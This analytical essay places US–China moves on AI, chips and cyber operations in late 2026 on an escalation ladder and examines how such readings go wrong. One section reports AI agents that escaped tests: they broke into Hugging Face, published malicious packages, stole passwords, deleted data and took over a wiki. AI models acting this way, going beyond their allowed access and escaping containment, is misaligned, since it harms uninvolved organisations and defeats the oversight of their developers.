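Each pair of states starts from a baseline for the relationship as a whole: 0 for close partners, 250 for states that are neither friends nor enemies, 500 for a lesser rivalry and 750 for a severe one. A confrontation can add as many as 249 points. It adds more when both sides threaten or use force than when one side doesn't respond, and more still when people die. The effect of a confrontation between rivals fades over 36 months. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States and Cuba scored 835, the baseline of 750 plus 85 for the crisis.

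The US–China baseline rose from 250 to 750 after the communists took power in 1949 and fell to 500 in 1972, the year President Richard Nixon visited China. The baseline is useful because it keeps a month without incidents between rivals from looking like friendship. An act counts only if it is military, overt, deliberate and approved by a government, so even a US ban on all chip sales to China wouldn't change the score. The barometer therefore suits a separate ladder for military moves, though someone would first have to extend it beyond 2015.

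### What an average hides

Suppose the two governments hold ten consultations in one month, each scored +1, and one government imposes an embargo, scored −8. The average is (10 − 8)/11, or about +0.18, which makes the month look mildly friendly. If the data count each consultation twice, once for each government, the average rises to (20 − 8)/21, or about +0.57.

Real data show the same effect. Fan compared databases on years in which independent records show a conflict between two countries, such as a war or new sanctions. In those years the pair's average score was 1.47 points below its usual level in the language-model database, but only 0.12 below in GDELT. In a related test, GDELT recorded an event in the expected direction for 97% of the documented conflicts and acts of cooperation, so its small drop was not due to missing events. But it held a median of about 290 events for a pair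 in a conflict year, against three in the language-model database, and the routine reports outweighed the important ones in the average.

Adding scores instead of averaging them creates other problems, as Yonamine explains. Three stern demands at −4.9 each add up to −14.7, a worse score than the −10 for one military attack. And if one side gives military aid (+8.3) on the day the other destroys something without causing injuries (−8.3), the total is zero, the same as on a day with no events.

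Some researchers therefore drop the scores and count events in four groups: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. Pang's site uses these counts to calculate a monthly risk index. The index is the number of material conflict events plus half the number of verbal conflict events, divided by the total number of events. If a month has 100 events, including 12 of material conflict and 30 of verbal conflict, the index is (12 + 15)/100, or 27%.

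This index gives harsh words less weight than harsh acts, but a month with 54 insults and no hostile acts would also score 27%. It gives an Entity List addition the same weight as a missile strike, because it classes both as material conflict. If officials held 50 more meetings in the same month, the score would drop to 27/150, or 18%, even if neither side had withdrawn any measures.

### Reporting severity, average and trend

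An analyst can avoid much of this by reporting the most severe act, the average and the trend separately. Two invented months, scored with the 2007 table, show why this helps.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Ten consultations, one embargo | Two consultations, three criticisms |
| Most severe act | −8 | −2 |
| Average | +0.18 | −0.80 |

Relations got worse in April when measured by the average score, but better when measured by the most severe act. To place the rivalry on a ladder, the analyst needs the most severe act, because rungs rank acts. The average is a better guide to the tone of official contact. The analyst should also list earlier measures that continue, since the embargo is presumably still in force in April.

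Identifying a trend requires data from more than two months and a consistent source. Codes change between versions. Code 163 means halting negotiations in the 2007 table, for example, but Fan and colleagues use it for a tariff increase. Splicing two datasets could therefore produce a jump in the scores even if events had not changed.

A single coding error can determine which act counts as the most severe. If software wrongly coded one in every 1,000 of Pang's events as a military attack, there would be about three false attacks in an average month, and the worst score would be −10 in roughly 19 months out of 20. It is safer to take the most severe act from a short list that a person has checked, and to use machine-coded data for the trend. The Swedish list of 64 trade-war measures from 2018 to 2023 is a good model for the short list. An analyst has to compile the list for late 2026 by hand,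 because Xiang's database stops in 2024 and Pang's in April 2026.

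## Where the rivalry stood at the end of 2026

The hand-compiled list below runs from 1 September to 5 December 2026. It covers AI, chips, cyber operations and military uses of AI. A separate military ladder covers exercises near Taiwan, arms sales and alert levels, so this list can't be used to judge how calm the region was.

The list separates acts, which change something, from announcements, which are promises, threats, accusations or reports. An announcement goes on the same rung as the conduct it concerns. The label "restraint" marks an act that keeps a harsher measure from taking effect.

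Confidence is high if the government that acted published the measure, or if both governments confirm the event. It is medium if the only source is one government's account, and low if the only sources are unnamed officials or the sponsor is unknown. The rating applies to the event as worded, so "high" for an accusation means only that the government made the accusation.

| Date | Actor | Event | Rung | Kind | Confidence |
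|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | US | Accuses six Chinese companies of distillation | 5 | Announcement | High |
| 20–23 September | Both | Officials discuss AI during trade talks | 2 | Act | High |
| 24 September | Both | Promise another AI round and an incident channel | 2 | Announcement | High |
| 24 September | Both | Promise a memorandum on military crisis communication | 2 | Announcement | Medium |
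| 9 November | US | Extends its suspension of the Affiliates Rule | 4 | Act (restraint) | High |
| 9 November | China | Extends its suspension of rare-earth controls | 4 | Act (restraint) | High |
| 17 November | China | Threatens countermeasures over the remote-access rule | 4 | Announcement | High |
| 19 November | US | Puts the remote-access rule into force | 4 | Act | High |
| 19 November | Both | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | 2 | Act | High |
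| 20 November | Both | Said to agree that humans stay involved in military AI decisions | 2 | Announcement | Medium |
| 23 November | US | Moves to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List | 4 | Act | High |
| 24 November | China | Extends its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban | 4 | Act (restraint) | High |
| 4 December (reported) | Hackers linked to China, sponsor unknown | Enter CIA and FBI networks | 5 | Act | Low |

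The September talks get a high rating because both governments treat them as the start of a dialogue. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) gives the dates of the trade consultations that included the talks. The White House then promised a "next exchange" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

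One row can include moves in opposite directions. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration. The repeal removed the export-control category for AI model weights. This changed little in practice because BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, so the row still counts as a tightening.

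### Three readings

The highest rung with a confirmed act is 4, and the most severe act on that rung is the remote-access rule. The rule was clearly deliberate. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it days before a summit, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

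An act on rung 5 has probably occurred. Hackers tied to China were "most likely" behind several recent intrusions into US government systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). Bosch's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (2026) adds the Department of Agriculture to the victims and names the AI hacking tool as ARTEX. Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026) relies on the same *Times* report, so it does not count as a second confirmation. The description "tied to China" also does not specify whether the hackers work for the state.

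Spying can almost never count as confirmed under these confidence rules, because the government responsible denies it. Giving both figures, 4 confirmed and 5 probable, is therefore better than choosing one.

Rung 4 also has the most acts, five of the eight, but three of them are acts of restraint. If an analyst counts only new restrictions, rung 4 has two acts, the same as rung 2. The total also depends on how the analyst groups decisions. On 9 November China extended its suspension of measures against 16 American organisations, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports, and against 11 others. Counting these as separate acts would raise the total on rung 4 from five to seven.

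The highest confirmed rung has not changed since the summer. It was also 4 between June and August, because of China's August package of countermeasures. Within that rung, China retaliated against American restrictions in August, but in November it threatened to retaliate and a week later extended a waiver. Washington added restrictions in both periods.

### Four fields, four answers

| Field | June to August | 1 September to 5 December | Change |
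|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2, resting on a promise of talks made in May | 2, with a dialogue, two summits and a promised channel | More contact |
| Chips and minerals | 4, with new Chinese controls and the first H200 deliveries approved | 4, with two new US restrictions and three extended suspensions | Harsher on the US side, milder on the Chinese side |
| Cyber | 5 probable, on an official accusation | 5 probable, on unnamed officials' accounts | Unclear |
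| Military use of AI | 2, resting on the 2024 Lima statement | 2, resting on two new announcements | Slightly more contact |

Safety improved most, but mainly through promises. The Korea Times interpreted the promise of an AI exchange by November as referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, so the list includes that meeting and no separate round of talks.

Trade in chips and minerals doesn't necessarily return to normal when a control is suspended. In September, almost a year after Busan, the White House said in a fact sheet that the two countries were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels". When China extended its waiver for gallium, germanium and antimony, it kept the same 2024 notice's ban on exports of dual-use goods to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

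The cyber reading is the hardest to compare over time. In late August the Justice Department accused Chinese hackers of breaking into its own systems and those of NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. It said that a China-based firm, whose clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and its military, ran two of the platforms involved, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). This was an accusation on the record, so it would rate as medium confidence, while the December report rates as low. An analyst who accepted medium confidence as confirmation would put the summer at rung 5 and the autumn at rung 4. That drop may only mean that investigators had been working on the August cases for longer, not that the hacking had eased.

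The military reading is weak because it contains no acts. It rests on the promised memorandum and on Bessent's interview, which AsiaOne reported.

The answers differ partly because export rules are public and intelligence work is secret. As a result, there are many high-confidence rows for chips, while the cyber rows are few and appear late.

Bargaining also matters, because the trade truce gives each side something to lose if it adds tariffs or mineral controls. China's restraint in November is consistent with this. The truce doesn't cover spying. Talks continue despite the restrictions and the spying, because a leader can praise a summit without withdrawing a rule. Bessent anticipated this mixture of talks and conflict on 10 November, when he told an American audience that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, according to *US-China AI cooperation and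 competition*.

### Comparison with expert judgement

*Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey that CSIS ran from 1 to 18 December 2025, about six weeks after the Busan summit. The 79 respondents were former US officials and leading China experts, and most had more than 20 years' experience and knew Mandarin. They answered 17 questions on the overall relationship, trade, diplomacy and military affairs.

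| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are relations more stable than a year ago? | 26% agree, 18% neither, 57% disagree |
| Will the two sides keep their Busan commitments? | Just over half: both will keep some; 34%: neither will; 13%: only the US will; 3%: both will keep all |
| How will relations change in 2026? | About a third each for more antagonistic, more cooperative and the same |
| How has the risk of a US–China war over Taiwan in the next three years changed since a year ago? | 41% higher, 35% no change, 24% lower |
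| Where is Chinese military escalation most likely in 2026? | 43% South China Sea, 33% Taiwan Strait |

The respondents were not a random sample, and small differences between answers reflect only a few people. The 10-point gap between the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait is about eight people. CSIS says the 3% who expected both sides to keep every commitment was one respondent. One of 79 respondents would be 1.3%, so either only 30 to 40 people answered that question or one of the figures is wrong.

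The forecast about Busan has proved the most accurate. By September 2026 Bessent was satisfied with China's soybean purchases but not with its other farm purchases, and Washington still wanted more rare earths. The largest group had expected roughly this. The 34% who thought neither side would keep its commitments were too pessimistic, since both governments kept their main suspensions in place for the year and then extended them.

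The forecast about the relationship is harder to score. Respondents who expected more cooperation can point to three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, and those who expected more antagonism can point to the remote-access rule. Those who expected little change agree best with the ladder, because its confirmed reading was 4 both when they answered and a year later. But the respondents were judging the whole relationship, and none of the 17 questions was about AI.

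Tsinghua University's CISS drew on interviews and a survey of dozens of senior experts to rank ten external risks to China in 2026. It judged each risk by its probability, its severity, how far China could control it and how closely it was linked to the others. Tension in the Taiwan Strait ranked first, relations with Japan second, technology and supply-chain decoupling from the United States third, and AI-enabled cyberattacks eighth.

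CISS correctly expected pressure on technology to peak in the second half of the year, around the US midterm elections. The remote-access rule came 13 days after the vote. CISS was less accurate about where the pressure would come from. It expected Congress to build a lasting system of containment while the White House continued to act unpredictably, but the executive branch wrote the year's main restriction, and the bill to license remote access directly was still pending in the Senate.

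The larger forecast, that American policy would turn from "transactional shocks" to "systemic containment", has proved only half right. Washington restricted the rental of computing power, but it kept the Affiliates Rule suspended and kept allowing sales of H200 chips.

CISS also warned that China's quarrel with Japan could affect the Shenzhen summit, but Trump and Xi met there as planned. CISS ranked AI-enabled cyberattacks eighth among dangers to China, which now looks low. The breaches in Washington are only indirect evidence of this, because the ranking was about China. The discovery of flaws in widely used encryption, which the US government heard about first, is better evidence.

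The American respondents and the Chinese experts both worried a great deal about Taiwan, but it hardly figures in the ladder's reading of 4, which is based on chips. The results differ because CISS ranked possible events partly by how bad they would be, while the ladder records what governments have done about AI. After a quiet year in the Taiwan Strait, the experts would still see a high risk of war, but there would be no new measures to add to the list.

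Commentators emphasised different events after the November talks. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, told Global Times that the extended mineral waiver showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Because the ministry itself granted the waiver, the remark is better evidence of how Beijing wanted the decision to be seen than of why Beijing made it. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington would test the détente. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported a brief hug between the leaders and noted that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

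Rhodium Group's forecast of a muddled middle course fits the American side of the list better than the optimistic or pessimistic accounts do, because within 15 days in November Washington extended one suspension, issued one new rule and moved to blacklist seven companies.

### Other ways of counting

| What the analyst counts | Highest rung | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed acts of governments | 4 | Nothing, since this is the basic reading |
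| Probable espionage as well | 5 | The breaches reported in December count |
| No espionage at all | 4 | The cyber field has no reading |
| All routine spying | 5 | The reading is 5 in any year |
| Private companies' acts as well | 5 | Distillation campaigns count as theft |

Leaving out espionage removes both rows on rung 5 and makes a second figure unnecessary. Rung 4 then accounts for five of seven acts instead of five of eight. The result is simpler, but it is a poor guide to danger if the hackers in American networks could also do damage there.

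Counting acts by private companies and academics would widen the reading at both ends. Papers written jointly by American and Chinese academics would add acts on rung 1. On rung 5, Anthropic's records of distillation are firmer evidence than the anonymous reports of the December breaches, although the company had to infer who was behind the fake accounts.

Another good reason to list companies separately is that some of their decisions contradict their governments' policies. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in mid-November although Washington had approved the sales. Counting this as an act of the American side would make it look as if the government had imposed a new restriction.

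### What would move the reading

The overall reading would rise from 4 to 5 if the US government formally blamed the Chinese state for the CIA and FBI breaches and then responded, for example with indictments or sanctions. It would also rise to 5 if either government showed that the other had stolen the weights of a leading model. It would fall to 3 only if both sides repealed their main controls. Suspending them would not be enough, because a suspended control can return on a fixed date.

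| Field and present rung | One rung up | One rung down |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, 2 | Either side calls off the dialogue and sets no new date | State-funded institutes in both countries test a model together |
| Chips and minerals, 4 | A government steals chip designs | Both sides repeal their main controls and compete through subsidies |
| Cyber, 5 probable | Investigators find that an intruder altered data or spoiled a training run | Victims and security companies report far fewer break-ins for a year or more |
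| Military use of AI, 2 | Either side breaks off work on the crisis memorandum | The two militaries exchange technical evidence that people control their systems |

Some of these signs are much easier to observe than others. Journalists would report a cancelled dialogue within hours, but sabotage could stay secret. A fall in reported break-ins could simply mean that the hackers had become better at hiding.

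Many important changes would leave the rung number as it is. Even a complete American ban on chip sales would still be on rung 4. The same is true of what may happen on several dates in early 2027:

- Around 10 January, the trade truce, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and China's rare-earth waivers run out.
- On 19 January, public comments on the remote-access rule close. BIS could then soften the threshold for data centres or extend the rule.
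- On 27 January, China's waiver for gallium, germanium and antimony ends. This is Beijing's easiest opportunity to answer the remote-access rule.
- On 17 February, data centres that already serve large Chinese customers must have their licences. Refusals would cut off computing power that Chinese developers are using now, so Beijing would have more reason to retaliate than it had in November.

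## How ladder readings go wrong

The reading for late 2026, with rung 4 confirmed and rung 5 probable, describes what the two governments have done. It is much less reliable for judging how close a war is, what the other side intends and what to do next, though officials will want to use it for those purposes too.

### Assuming that moves come in order

Governments may not have to climb an escalation ladder one rung at a time. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, Hersman (2020) argues that a crisis between nuclear powers could jump from low-level hostility to the brink of nuclear war through openings called "wormholes". A rivalry on rung 4 that looks four steps away from war may therefore be closer to it.

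Hersman starts from the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder proposed in 1965. If neither of two nuclear powers can win a nuclear war, both may feel free to fight at lower levels. Hersman doubts that the lower levels are still separate from the top one, for three reasons. Disinformation can turn people against their own leaders during a crisis. Armed forces increasingly use the same satellites and communications for conventional and nuclear missions, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle could also leave a country unable to detect a nuclear launch. And small nuclear powers may take risks because they expect a larger one to rescue them.

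AI could create similar chances for misreading. Suppose Chinese hackers enter an American cloud company's network to copy a model, and the network also runs missile-warning software. The hackers think they are on rung 5, but American commanders may fear that the intrusion is the first move of rung 8.

Hersman's main recent case is the India–Pakistan crisis of February 2019. A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, and within two weeks India bombed a target inside Pakistan. Pakistan struck back, shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. India said it had also shot down a Pakistani F-16, but two US defence officials said an American count had found none missing. The case shows how quickly a crisis can reach air strikes. It is weaker evidence for a jump to the nuclear level, because it stopped well short of that. Hersman even suggests that the conflicting stories let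 both governments claim victory and stop, though perhaps only until the next crisis.

Even rare jumps can matter a great deal. Suppose each of the four steps from rung 4 to rung 8 has a 10% chance of happening in a given year once the one before it has happened. The chance of climbing all four is then 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If there is also a 1% chance of a direct jump from rung 4 to rung 8, an analyst who models only the steps will miss about 99% of the risk of reaching rung 8.

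Phrases like "still four rungs from war" are a sign of this error, because they imply that the number of rungs left shows how much warning there will be. A good check is to name, for each field, an event that could lead straight to rung 8, and to list the networks and satellites that serve more than one purpose. Hersman recommends that senior officials rehearse such crises, since it may no longer be possible to separate these shared systems.

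A commentary on Hersman's article from CSIS accepts that Kahn's ladder is too linear for South Asia but considers it a useful framework. Kahn himself never expected a crisis to follow the rungs in order. An analyst needs some idea of the usual steps to notice that a crisis has skipped several.

### Assuming that both sides see the same ladder

In *Managing Conflict*, Kaufman and Hartnett (2016) studied more than two dozen writings from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), most published since 2008. The writings describe five stages of conflict.

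| Stage | What happens | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Interests clash in diplomacy, trade or another non-military field | Prevent a military conflict |
| Military crisis | Armed forces become involved | Guide events "in a favorable direction" |
| Armed conflict | Forces fight on a small scale, but the countries are not at war | Prevent a war |
| Local war | A state uses limited force for a limited political goal | Seize the initiative and win |
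| Total war | Each side tries to destroy the other's ability to fight | Not discussed, because the authors consider it unlikely |

Kaufman and Hartnett avoid the term "escalation ladder" for these stages because it would force Chinese ideas into American categories. The stages fit the eight-rung ladder poorly, since most of rungs 4 to 7 would fall within the first stage and rung 8 would cover parts of the other four.

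The middle stages are the most dangerous. Some PLA authors call them "quasi-war", in which forces try to prevent a war while preparing to win it. One author describes a Chinese naval vessel firing warning shots, and even shots meant to cause damage, to deter a foreign ship. An American officer would probably see that as an attack. Some also treat cyber and space operations as less escalatory than ordinary combat. A Chinese commander might therefore choose a rung 7 act as the restrained option while Washington saw it as a step towards war. The texts do not specify where war begins or discuss how foreigners might interpret such acts.

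The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 shows how differently the two sides can judge the same events. China held exercises and fired missiles into the sea about 56 km from Taiwan's main commercial ports, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* (Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow), Amanda Hsiao of the International Crisis Group explains that two Chinese scholars consider this successful crisis management because it taught Washington how sensitive Taiwan was. One of them, Chen Xiancai, writes that escalation is "often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict". American officials could just as easily conclude that their carriers had made China stop. If both sides believe that escalation worked, both have a reason to escalate again.

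These writings are uncertain evidence of what Beijing would do. Joel Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, points out that the scholars are civilians whose views senior officers may not share. Kaufman and Hartnett could not tell whether the PLA had adopted its authors' principles as doctrine, and their sources are now at least ten years old. Kaufman and Hartnett also found some PLA authors paying more attention to accidental and inadvertent escalation than before.

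More recent work suggests that the gap remains. A study reprinted by Asia Times finds that Chinese analysts still treat escalation as an "engineering problem" that leaders can control by following the right principles. Kaufman, in *Planning for Escalation*, expects this confidence to grow with the PLA's capabilities.

An analyst who writes that Beijing "chose restraint" and cites only the rung number is probably making this error. The remedy is to place each act twice, as Washington would and as Beijing would, and to support the second placement with statements by Chinese officials. Kaufman wants the two governments to tell each other which acts they consider unambiguously escalatory, even if they keep other thresholds vague. People who use ladders can fairly answer that writing two lists is the easiest way to find disagreements over where an act belongs.

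### Taking an accident or a private act for a state's move

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to see other governments as more centralised and better coordinated than they are, which makes accidents look planned. In 2026 AI agents created several new situations in which officials could make this mistake.

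The best-known case began around the weekend of 11 July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware. On 16 July, Hugging Face published a warning without knowing who was responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI models were responsible.

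Anthropic then searched its records and found similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that a misconfigured test had connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One system belonged to a security company unknown to the model. The model stole the company's passwords and used them to get further into its systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.

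Suppose the package had instead reached a Chinese security company that protects power stations. Its engineers would find that foreign code had stolen passwords and that someone had used them to log in. With no ransom demand, they would probably suspect an intelligence service. In the Hugging Face case, too, the intruder looked through cybersecurity data and ignored anything a criminal could sell.

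Beijing might then ask Washington for an explanation. American agencies would truthfully deny involvement, but Chinese officials would expect a denial even if the agencies were responsible. If the company needed ten days to discover its mistake, Beijing could accuse the United States or retaliate before then, and a late confession would look like a cover story. A Chinese analyst would record an American act on rung 5, or on rung 6 if the model had deleted data, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in another of Anthropic's cases. An American analyst, having recorded nothing, would see the Chinese response as unprovoked.

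The 2026 cases suggest what an incident channel would have to convey.

| Message | Why it is needed | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A victim's question, with times and network addresses | The developer may not know that its agent got out | Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did |
| A developer's warning, sent before it knows the cause | The victim may not know that anything happened | The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing |
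| Whether the agent has stopped, and what it took or left behind | Stolen passwords still work after the agent stops | The package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems |
| Who ran the system, and whether a government was involved | A state's test is not the same as a state's attack | A British government institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions |
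| What is still uncertain, with a promise to correct it | The first explanation may be wrong | Anthropic revised its account in September |

The last message may be the hardest to send, because an early explanation can turn out to be wrong. In July Anthropic thought that its models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A government that had given its rival the July explanation would have had to correct it, and the rival, if suspicious, might have taken the correction for a second lie.

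Companies may also keep quiet about incidents. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki.

Officials can also make the opposite mistake and excuse a state's act as an accident or a company's initiative. The dispute over distillation shows how hard it can be to tell a state's act from a company's. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that in September US agencies described Chinese developers buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. Buying subscriptions looks like company business, but the agencies thought Beijing probably knew.

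An analyst can avoid both mistakes by recording separately who ran the system, who ordered the act and who knew about it. Saying "China did this" or "the US did this" is justified only when there is evidence that the country ordered the act. Until then the act can stay on the list with an unknown sponsor, as the December breaches of the CIA and FBI do. The ladder is still useful in such cases because it shows how much depends on who the sponsor was.

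### Reading defence as attack

Jervis also wrote the best-known account of the security dilemma, in a 1978 article. The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He thought it was worst when nobody could tell defensive measures from offensive ones and attacking was easier than defending.

Officials often can't tell defensive uses of AI from offensive ones. A company can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its own systems or to break into someone else's. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. Their existence was enough to put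 them in an article about threats. The article may also have had domestic purposes, since the first danger it listed was to China's political security.

Securing a data centre could cause similar alarm. If American laboratories hired armed guards, cut their networks off from the internet and stopped publishing research, they would be taking sensible precautions against theft, but a secret military project would take the same ones. These measures would also deprive Beijing of information. AI capabilities are already harder to count than missiles or aircraft, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, so the two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

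Secrecy can frighten a rival even if the rival's best guess about the size of the gap doesn't change. Suppose Chinese analysts estimate from published research that the American lead is between four and eight months. Once the laboratories stop publishing, the analysts can say only that it is between zero and twelve. The middle of the range is still six months, but a planner preparing for the worst case must now assume a lead of twelve months instead of eight.

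Companies would do better to protect their laboratories and be open about their models than to leave the laboratories unprotected, although supporters of MAIM would accept some of the risk of weaker security. A company can lock up a model's weights and still publish what the model can do, let outsiders test it and say roughly how much computing power it used. This openness would not satisfy a rival that suspected a second, hidden project, but it would remove some of the reasons for alarm.

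It would also be a mistake to assume that every suspicious measure is defensive. Jervis argued that the spiral model, in which threats backfire, fits a state that mainly wants security. Many historians see the powers of 1914 this way. The deterrence model fits a state that wants to expand, like Germany in the 1930s. The right policy depends on what the other side wants, which a state can't observe.

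Calling the same measure "protection" when Washington takes it and "preparation" when Beijing does is a warning sign. The analyst can ask what each government would do differently if it were planning an attack, then look for evidence of it. The ladder needs no change, because hardening a site belongs on rung 3 whatever a rival thinks of it. The rival's likely reaction should go in a note beside the entry.

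### Letting the ladder or the word "race" choose the policy

An official with a list of measures ranked by severity may come to see the next one up as the natural response when one fails. If export controls have not stopped Chinese progress, the next measures on the list are theft and then sabotage. But the failure of export controls doesn't make sabotage a good idea. The controls might have failed because enforcement was weak, in which case the obvious remedy would be a better rule on the same rung.

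Many writers make a similar complaint about the word "race", which they argue is self-fulfilling. If Americans believe they are in a race, they cut safeguards to go faster. Beijing sees this and speeds up too, which makes the belief true.

There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how governments and companies use competition with China as a reason to drop safety rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. That year OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri thinks this reasoning persists partly because it suits companies that want to avoid oversight.

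The evidence that American talk makes China race is much weaker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns the United States not to provoke a race, but it also finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That finding counts against a strong version of the claim, because American race talk has gone on for several years. China's drive to make its own chips is easier to explain as a response to the export controls than to talk.

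Critics of the self-fulfilling claim can add that the two countries in RAND's prisoner's dilemma would have the same incentives to hurry whatever they called their rivalry. American policy also hasn't followed the slogan consistently. Congress did not enact the ban on state rules, and Trump allowed Nvidia to sell powerful chips to China even though he has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

But talk can change incentives by changing what each side believes. In RAND's coordination game, where each country hurries if it expects the other to, constant talk of a race could create that expectation even if neither government wanted a race. The claim that such talk can start a race is therefore plausible while both sides are undecided. It would be more convincing if Chinese officials began citing American rhetoric as a reason for a Chinese crash programme. So far, race talk has had a more visible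 effect on American arguments about regulation than on Chinese decisions.

A reader can catch this error by checking whether all the options in a policy paper lie above the present rung. If they do, they probably came from the ladder rather than from the policy's aim. A sound paper starts with the aim and includes at least one measure below the present rung, one on it and the option of doing nothing. It also replaces "race" with a specific claim about who is ahead, in what, and what the leader would gain.

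Defenders of ladders reply, with good reason, that a ladder helps leaders see more of their choices. Kahn built his to give them options other than surrender and all-out war. An official with only a vague sense of "getting tougher" may overlook talks, narrower rules or a suspended control, all of which are on the eight-rung ladder.
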